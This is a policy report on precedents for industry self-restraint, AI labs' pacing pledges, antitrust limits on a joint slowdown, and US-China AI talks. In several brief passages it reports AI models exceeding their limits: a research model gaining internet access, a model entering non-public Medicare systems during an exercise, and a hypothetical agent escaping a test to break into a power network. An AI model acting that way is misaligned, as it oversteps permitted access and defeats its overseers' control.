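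King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the reports of toxic emissions that American factories have had to file with the government since 1987. Their data ran up to 1996 and covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but members owned about a third of the facilities.

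King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that level. Finally, they averaged the scores of each firm's facilities and compared how the averages changed from year to year.

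Dirtier firms were more likely to join, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was 0.045 points a year, on a scale where one point is roughly the typical spread among similar facilities. In a separate before-and-after comparison, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped most by drawing attention to companies outside it. They also think membership hid poor performers, who could join and look like everyone else.

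The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, though that test relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later used a different method and also found that members did worse. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), they followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the kinds of firm that join. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, which would cancel almost four years of the industry's average progress.

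The association made independent certification compulsory in 2005. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of 1,460 facilities, found no significant effect on accidents. So adding inspectors isn't always enough, perhaps because these inspectors checked management systems rather than results.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

In 2002, scientists built a working poliovirus from DNA they had ordered by mail. The geneticist George Church proposed in 2004 that companies that sell DNA screen every order for dangerous sequences. In June 2006, a *Guardian* reporter bought a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA for delivery to a house in London. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), seven companies formed a consortium that summer to agree on precautions, but it depended on volunteers and eventually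 became inactive.

A group of German companies drafted a stricter code in 2008, under which experts would examine any suspicious match. The following summer two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a rival standard that was faster and cheaper because it left out the experts. Critics said it was weaker than what many companies already did, and the two companies withdrew it within months. On November 19, 2009, they and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, with a protocol much like the German one. Members compare every order with databases of known sequences, have an expert review any match to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, check who the customer is, and keep records for eight years.

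The consortium's five founders had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, an announcement on the website of ATUM, a member. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* reports that the consortium now has 36 members with about 80% of the market. Its reach therefore seems to have hardly changed in 17 years, although the first figure measures capacity and the second measures market share. A buyer with bad intentions needs only one careless supplier outside the consortium.

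Screening by consortium members has gaps too. In a 2024 test, 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply disguised DNA from which a skilled buyer could have recovered sequences of the 1918 influenza virus. Twelve of the companies belonged to the consortium. The consortium replied that the test was misleading because its members knew the orders came from people linked to well-known MIT laboratories. In 2025 another team showed that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that some screening software missed them. The updated software caught all but 3%.

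Screening also takes up a growing share of a supplier's costs, because DNA keeps getting cheaper while expert reviewers do not. Companies that skip screening therefore have an advantage, and large American suppliers now support a law that would bind everyone. A federal advisory board recommended in December 2006 that publicly funded researchers buy only from companies that screen. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and a funding requirement in 2024, which it withdrew and then replaced on November 5, 2026. The new policy has independent tests and real penalties, but it won't be fully in force until October 2027 and doesn't cover privately funded buyers, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

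### Are industry agreements faster but shallower?

| Case | Time to agreement | Who took part | Outside enforcement | Cost of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | 3 months, from the MIT meeting | The few laboratories able to do the work | None at first, then NIH grant conditions | Delayed experiments |
| INPO | About 7 months, from the accident | American nuclear utilities (27 in a later count) | NRC and insurers | Intrusive inspections and occasional shutdowns |
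| Responsible Care (US) | Nearly 5 years, from Bhopal | 130 chemical firms in 1990 | None | Low, since members set their own targets |
| DNA screening protocol | About 5.4 years, from Church's proposal | 5 companies at first, now 36 | None until the 2026 policy | Expert review of suspicious orders |

All four took less than the median of about eight and a half years for the treaties described earlier. Like the list of treaties, this one leaves out failures, such as the DNA companies' consortium of 2006. Two of the times are measured from an accident rather than a proposal.

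Responsible Care is the weakest example of an industry restraining itself quickly. The American chemical industry took nearly five years to adopt a programme with self-chosen targets, even though the Canadian industry had already designed one. The United States and Russia took less than two years to bring New START into force, and that treaty included inspections. Both agreements had a model to copy, so the difference is partly due to how much the parties to each wanted the result.

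INPO is a counterexample to the claim that fast industry agreements are shallow, since it took months to create and its inspections go further than the government's. But the NRC could already close plants, and federal law had already tied the owners together financially. Without these conditions, INPO might have had no more power than the chemical association. The moratorium was also deep, since it stopped the listed experiments completely, but it covered little research and the Asilomar conference relaxed it after only seven months.

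In the DNA case, the companies had a voluntary protocol within three years of the advisory board's recommendation, but the government will have taken almost 21 years to bring a binding funding rule fully into force. Among the treaties, only the Chemical Weapons Convention took longer.

### Which of these features frontier AI has

Like nuclear power in 1979, frontier AI has few companies, and an accident at one could bring public anger and new laws down on all of them. That gives each company a reason to care how the others behave. But American utilities faced little competition, partly because of government regulation, so a utility lost nothing by teaching another to run its reactors safely. AI companies compete for the same customers and investors, and their Chinese rivals would be outside any American scheme. AI companies also don't share liability the way reactor owners do, and the United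 States has no AI regulator comparable to the NRC.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for oil companies. The commission's co-chairman, William Reilly, said any such body would supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). The same would probably be true of a body for AI developers.

AI developers would also have to give up much more under a rule that slows their work than participants did under most of these agreements. Of the four, only the recombinant DNA moratorium called for people to stop their main work, and those researchers had nothing to sell. The signatories of Berg's letter could also postpone their own experiments, whereas the AI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* don't decide what their companies train.

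DNA screening is also like AI safety testing in that both have to detect new dangers as the technology changes. The consortium has revised its screening protocol several times since 2009, and AI developers would have to revise a joint rule far more often.

Checking whether such a rule was working would also be harder. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because the law required every large chemical plant to report its emissions, and their results still appeared eleven years after the programme began. AI companies publish much less data that would allow such a comparison, so a weak agreement could look successful for years.

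## What AI companies have agreed, and what antitrust law allows

Since 2023, AI companies and their employees have signed letters, made promises to governments and tested each other's models. But no two frontier developers have announced a joint limit on how fast they develop AI. The only limits so far are those OpenAI and Anthropic each set for themselves. American antitrust law may be part of the reason, because it restricts what competitors can agree on, and a joint slowdown could count as a cartel.

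In the table, a declaration states an opinion or makes a request, a promise commits a company to some action, and a limit actually holds back development.

| Date | Step | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter asking for a six-month pause | Declaration |
| From July 2023 | Eight commitments to the White House | Promise |
| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum founded | Joint body for sharing information |
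| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Promise, with thresholds each company sets itself |
| Summer 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models | Joint work |
| June 2026 | Anthropic expects to pause if rivals verifiably do | Conditional promise, loosely worded |
| July 28, 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Declaration |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Limit on one company |
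| September 12, 2026 | Leading figures at four companies endorse a slower pace | Declaration |
| September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI offer access to outside evaluators | Promise |
| September 20 – October 1, 2026 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Limit on one company |
| September 29, 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Promise |
| By early December 2026 | Anthropic puts off pre-training its next model until at least January | Limit on one company |

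### Early promises and joint work

Tens of thousands of people signed the March 2023 letter, but no laboratory paused. Felstead (2026) suggests in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that none could be confident the others would follow. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful AI goes wrong. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If both are right, a pause would be more useful today than in 2023, but no easier to start.

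The White House commitments covered areas such as security testing and the protection of model weights, but didn't restrict the speed of development. In Seoul, companies promised not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't control, which might have limited development, but each company set its own thresholds. Compliance with both sets of promises has been uneven.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to work together on safety. Amazon and Meta have since joined, but SpaceXAI and smaller developers haven't, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Members share some information about risks. But the forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that they had been careful about even discussing how to identify distillation and, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it. Distillation means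 training one model on another's outputs, and Chinese companies have used it to copy abilities of American models. All the forum's members would gain from stopping this copying, so conflicting interests probably don't fully explain their caution.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models. Joint work that needs access to unreleased models may carry more antitrust risk, according to Lawfare. That is a problem for pacing AI development, because companies would need to know what their rivals are training now.

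Anthropic organised a larger joint effort, Project Glasswing, in spring 2026. The company held back the public release of its model Claude Mythos, which was very good at finding security flaws, and gave more than 40 companies access so that they could repair their own systems. Singh, writing for the competition-policy site ProMarket, notes that Google took part but OpenAI did not. The project didn't require any other developer to delay a release.

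### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety policies depend partly on what their competitors do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 let the company relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the rival. This makes some sense for a single company, because strict safeguards on one model prevent less harm if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere, but clauses like this let one careless release weaken everyone's safeguards.

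Anthropic offered the reverse in June 2026, in an essay titled *When AI builds itself*. In the passage Felstead quotes, the company writes that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Here Anthropic is predicting its own behavior rather than making a firm commitment. It wanted several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check on each other.

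Suppose three developers each promised to pause if the other two verifiably did. All three could keep racing without breaking their promises, because nobody's condition would be met. To pause together, they would need a common starting date and a way to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic acknowledged that rivals would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides, which is much harder than listing those terms.

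Some observers thought a slowdown was hopeless. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of one, partly because Elon Musk would never slow down. Three months later Musk endorsed a slowdown, though that does not mean he will carry it out.

### From the July letter to the White House accord

*Pacing the Frontier*, which has 1,171 signatories, asks only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance ..." for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". The tools are meant to slow the automation of AI research rather than AI in general.

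Most signatories have no say over what their companies train, but some do. They include Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Thinking Machines chief scientist John Schulman added that laboratories should start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. on September 12. According to Berkowitz's timeline, Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis agreed at 7 p.m. Musk's support was the most surprising, because he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. That night David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

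OpenAI had already done so once, and soon did it again. In August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Together the pauses lasted about 25 days, less than a fifth of the 4.3 months METR's time horizon takes to double. The pauses did limit OpenAI's work, but they weren't coordination, because they responded to problems inside the company and restarting didn't depend on what its rivals did.

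On September 15, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, revealed that the company had been cooperating on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). One joint project is a standards body based on a proposal by Hassabis. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (Digital Journal, 2026) reports that it is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. However, FINRA may be a misleading model. Most brokers that deal with the public have to join it, and a federal agency reviews its rules. An AI body founded by companies would at first have neither compulsory membership nor federal review, so it might look more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care program.

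Two weeks later, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia at the White House meeting. The accord included companies beyond the four of September 12, but none from outside the United States. It creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026). It also doesn't set a speed limit, though audits could one day help to check compliance with one.

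### Amodei's proposals and Anthropic's own actions

Amodei's September essay has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products.
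2. *Democratic coordination.* Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Amodei expects some of this to need government help for legal reasons.
3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. He calls placing evaluators inside AI companies the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. But evaluators can expose secret racing only if they are allowed to tell someone outside the company what they find.

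*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors without people), and pacing the frontier. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

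Suppose that without the wait, a company would produce a much stronger model every four months, and each model would start work on its successor immediately. The wait would stretch the cycle to six or seven months, slowing progress by 33% to 43%. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the company could continue research with its older models during the wait. It might also avoid the wait by releasing several modest improvements instead of one large one, depending on how the law defined "much stronger".

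Anthropic has put only part of this into practice.

| Measure | What Anthropic has done | What Amodei proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Committed in September and has begun working with them | A legal duty for every frontier company |
| Risk assessment | Publishes reports on its own models | A legal duty |
| Slower development | Put off one pre-training run until at least January | A legal wait between much stronger models, and limits on the pace of the frontier |
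| Common standards | Is working with OpenAI and Google on a standards body | Standards and speed limits across democracies |
| Agreement with China | Nothing, since only governments can conclude one | An international deal, with export controls on chips kept in place |

Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary actions as first steps that it hopes to formalise. Until then, the company can reverse them on its own. In the November essay, he also rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. The June statement concerned what Anthropic would do if others paused, so the two don't strictly contradict each other. But a company that considers a pause infeasible is unlikely to put much effort into arranging one.

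### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few types as *illegal per se*, which means companies can't defend them as justified.

An agreement to produce less is one of those types. If oil companies agree to pump less oil, customers pay more, and courts don't ask whether the companies had a good reason. An agreement to pause AI development has the same form, because competitors would be agreeing not to make or sell better products. Felstead cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn output limits this way. The Court still applied the rule of reason in that case, because sports teams can't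 hold games without agreeing on some things. AI companies can plainly sell AI without joint rules, which would weaken a similar argument from them.

AI companies might lose even if a court reviews their agreement under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies because the possible harm would be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. No court has yet decided that question for AI, and a company that loses may owe three times the damages.

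The first lawsuit came six days after the September endorsements. Four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of all subscribers, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They claim that the companies made subscriptions less valuable by agreeing to slow down. They trace the coordination back to the July letter, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

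The plaintiffs need to show an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that competitors behaving alike is not enough by itself. Altman's statement that he agreed with Amodei could mean only that he shared the opinion. The companies also hadn't agreed on any particular speed, which makes it hard to say what subscribers lost. Private messages might reveal an agreement, and plaintiffs can usually demand those if a judge lets the case proceed.

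The plaintiffs in the suit don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. So even on their view of the law, OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay were legal.

### Commitment makes a pause riskier

Felstead illustrates the problem with a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Testers examine frontier models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on what makes the companies pause.

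| Why a company stops | How reliable the pause is | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Its own decision, under public pressure | Low | Low, since there is no agreement |
| Its separate contract with an auditor that all the companies use | Higher | Medium, since one company's failed test still stops the others |
| A formal agreement among the companies | Higher | High, possibly illegal per se |
| A law | Highest, if the government enforces it | Very low |

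Verification, notification and penalties for cheating help a pause last, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Companies that want to avoid legal risk will therefore prefer vague arrangements that fail easily. Singh notes that, in the Justice Department's view, companies can break the law by sharing information even if they don't agree on prices. Having evaluators report to the government rather than to rival companies might reduce this risk.

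A joint promise to follow Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait would raise the same issue. Just Security gives a similar example, in which several companies want to show the government their models for longer than the 30 days in its voluntary review. Any one of them could lawfully do so alone, but would fall behind. If they all agreed to do it, they might be restricting output.

### Ways to get permission, and how long they take

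Companies can ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, which says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, or ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for an advisory opinion. Just Security reports that these often take months, but in March 2020 the two agencies promised to answer requests about COVID-19 within seven days of receiving the necessary information. The Justice Department soon cleared several joint efforts to supply medical equipment. Singh notes that such a letter doesn't prevent the department from suing later. It also doesn't bind state governments or private plaintiffs, such as the four subscribers.

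If the "narrow waiver" that Amodei wants for certain safety conversations were only a promise by federal agencies not to sue, others could still sue the companies.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives formal joint ventures rule-of-reason treatment and lower damages if they notify the government. Just Security considers it a poor fit, because researchers who discover a danger need to call their counterparts quickly, without first drafting a contract. The Defense Production Act allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants an antitrust defence. The Federal Emergency Management Agency sponsored one for medical supplies that took effect in August 2020, about five months after the national emergency began. Using the act for a pause would be unusual, because it is meant to increase production.

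Better general guidance would help too. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024 and opened an inquiry into replacing them on February 23, 2026. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented think tank, welcomed the inquiry, arguing that collaboration in AI can promote competition. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026) warned that some collaborations hide price fixing and that courts already allow too many. ICLE, an American think tank on law and economics, asked for safe harbours covering groups with up to 20% of a market, or 25% for joint research. A slowdown would be pointless without the leading AI companies, and these safe harbours wouldn't protect one that included them, because together they must have far more than a quarter of the market.

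A more direct solution would be the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which members of both parties introduced on July 23, 2026. It would protect companies that share information about serious AI risks or coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI. The risks include weapons, theft by hostile countries, and AI that people can no longer oversee or turn off. Before a coordinated delay, companies would have to notify the Justice Department, which could ask a court to stop conduct that violated antitrust law. In a lawsuit, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address those risks. That could be hard to prove if slowing down also saved them money.

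The Just Security article comes from people who helped to shape the bill, so it is not a neutral source, but it cites a useful precedent. In April 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies remained uncertain, and Congress passed a law to protect them 20 months later, in December 2015. At the recent rate measured by METR, the length of tasks AI can handle would grow about 25-fold in that time. Kitson reported in September that the new bill had gone into a defence act, but that Congress was unlikely to adopt AI legislation before the end of the year.

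### Where lawyers disagree

Lawyers disagree about whether companies need new permission. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Altman and Lehane have also said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption. Felstead and Just Security reply that legal uncertainty alone is enough to stop cautious company lawyers from approving contact with rivals. Much of this disagreement can be resolved by specifying what the companies want to do. Sharing test methods or warnings about security flaws is probably legal already, but Congress would probably have to change the law before companies could make a binding agreement to train weaker models than competition would produce.

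Lawyers also differ over whether a court may weigh safety against competition. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explores whether professional ethics rules could make this possible. Doctors and lawyers have bodies that set standards, and the Supreme Court has sometimes judged such standards by the rule of reason. A similar body for AI engineers could forbid its members to build unsafe systems. To be judged the same way, the rule would have to correct some market failure, such as customers' inability to judge safety, and could not directly affect prices or output. The paper claims only that the argument is plausible enough to make in court. The argument also seems to suit a ban on particular unsafe practices better than a limit on the pace of AI development, which affects output by design.

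In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance or prompt review letters instead. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another objected that agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to trade off competition against safety. The experts were anonymous and the Chamber published only a selection of their answers, so the results show the range of opinion better than how common each view is.

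The agencies that would have to give permission seem reluctant. The Trump administration called the companies' request for a broad exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

A law that required frontier developers to stop at certain thresholds would avoid most of these disputes, because companies wouldn't be conspiring by obeying it. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Its chances may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, although Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says the White House may respond coolly. Competitors are generally allowed to lobby together for such a law, even if they couldn't lawfully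 agree among themselves to do what it would require.

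## What governments have agreed about frontier AI

Governments can order every developer on their territory to slow down, and companies that obey would have no antitrust problem. By early December 2026, no two governments had agreed to give such an order. The United States and China, home to nearly all frontier developers, had agreed only to discuss AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. The European Union had binding rules but took more than five years to make them enforceable.

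### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

| Date | Step | Content | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU recognise that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm, and agree to study the risks | None |
| May 2024 | US–China talks in Geneva | Officials exchange views on AI risks | None, and no joint statement |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi meeting in Lima | People, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |
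| May 2026 | Trump–Xi summit in Beijing | New channels for consultation | Political statement |
| September 25, 2026 | Trump–Xi summit in Washington | An AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Political commitment, in two separate texts |
| November 19, 2026 | Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen | Trump reports support for "minimum guardrails" | None |

The United States and China both signed a statement about frontier AI for the first time at Bletchley Park in England. The statement was easy to sign because it set no limits.

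The Geneva talks of May 14, 2024 lasted one day. The American side raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on its technology companies. The two governments didn't hold another formal dialogue on AI for 28 months. At METR's recent doubling time, the length of tasks AI can handle would grow about 90-fold in 28 months.

In November 2024, the United States and China stated that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the most specific thing the two countries have agreed about AI. Neither was planning to let a machine launch its missiles, so the agreement required little of them. The statement doesn't cover AI that detects an attack or advises a president, and it includes no means of checking compliance.

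Donald Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. Fudan University (2026) judged that the visit helped make strategic dialogue on AI more pragmatic. American and other specialists were more doubtful in DigiChina's *Forum*, which calls the promise of the new channels uncertain. According to Asia Times (2026), Reuters first reported on July 21 that a dialogue on AI was planned.

That dialogue began during trade talks in New York, the weekend before the September summit. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, so the claim doesn't conflict with the earlier talks in Geneva. Trump expected AI to be a big topic at the summit but wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to a post quoted in Business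 Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026).

### One agreement, two texts

The two governments published separate accounts of what their leaders had agreed in Washington. The American wording below comes from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

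| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Their status | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" |
| Their subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

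"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House reported that the United States and China had agreed to use it, but China's list of outcomes doesn't mention this and uses "AI" throughout. The difference may be only a matter of taste, but it could lead to a dispute if American officials later took "super intelligence" to mean only the most advanced systems. The Chinese text would then cover an incident involving a weaker model, while the American text would not.

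Neither text restricts developers, requires tests or provides for inspections. Just before the texts appeared, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. That description still seems fair, since the two governments committed only to talk.

### When to send a warning

An incident channel could keep governments from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese officials would see an attack from the United States and might retaliate. A prompt American warning could persuade them that it was an accident and help them stop the agent.

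For the channel to work, both sides need to know which incidents to report, how soon, to whom, and what the recipient should do. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what notice each side would owe. Nearly two months later, the public statements still didn't specify either, or who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

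Older agreements show how precisely countries can define when they must notify each other. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every test launch of a long-range missile, including the launch area and the expected area of impact. AI incidents are harder to define because they have no single visible event like a launch. If countries had to report minor incidents, they would send many trivial alerts and reveal a good deal about their laboratories. But a high threshold would leave officials arguing about whether to send a warning while an AI agent was still spreading.

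A government also can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. The Australian government didn't find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). An incident channel would work much better if both countries required developers to report incidents quickly. California already requires this of large developers, but they report to a state agency, which isn't part of the arrangement with China.

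A crisis line also works only if somebody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In September 2026, the two countries' armed forces agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Officials would have to decide which line to use if an AI agent attacked a military network.

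### Did the November dialogue take place?

The US-China dialogue on AI probably didn't take place as a separate formal meeting, though the public record leaves some doubt. On September 21, US Treasury Secretary Bessent said that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months (ifeng, *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题*, 2026). In a speech on November 10, he said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep people in control of them (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). He hoped to exchange standards for testing models during the APEC summit in Shenzhen (ifeng, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”*, 2026). On November 17, the day before the summit opened, the governments still hadn't announced a date for the dialogue.

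Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19. China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks and for AI to remain under human control, but mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he told other leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported.

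Five days later, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, still described the dialogue only as scheduled for November. The governments may regard the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it. Either way, they had apparently published no result by early December, such as a definition of an incident, a list of contacts or a date for the next meeting.

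### Who can test a model, and who can make a promise

The officials who lead the dialogue don't test models, and the people who test models can't commit their governments.

The Treasury leads the talks for the United States. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department, is the main federal body that evaluates frontier models, and it relies largely on developers' voluntary cooperation. A president can make a political commitment to China without Congress, but the next president can drop it. A treaty would need the Senate's approval, and Congress might still have to pass a law before an agency could stop a company's training run.

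China's government has more power over releases. Companies must register generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration before offering them to the public. But these checks focus on a model's output, including political content, rather than on whether the model could escape control. Much of the expertise on extreme risks is in universities and state-backed laboratories. Several of these formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in 2025 to work with foreign safety institutes, but it has no authority over developers. Only the Communist Party's top leaders could commit China to a limit, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether companies had been ordered to follow it and had done so.

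In Geneva in 2024, the US National Security Council and State Department met a delegation led by China's foreign ministry. By 2026, trade negotiators had taken over the AI talks, and China intends to handle the follow-up through them too, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This helps because trade officials meet often and have their leaders' confidence, but it also exposes the AI talks to disputes over tariffs and chips. The United States tightened its restrictions on selling AI chips to China three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the two countries' trade truce expires in January unless they extend it, as both leaders say they will. China set a discouraging precedent in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms-control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan.

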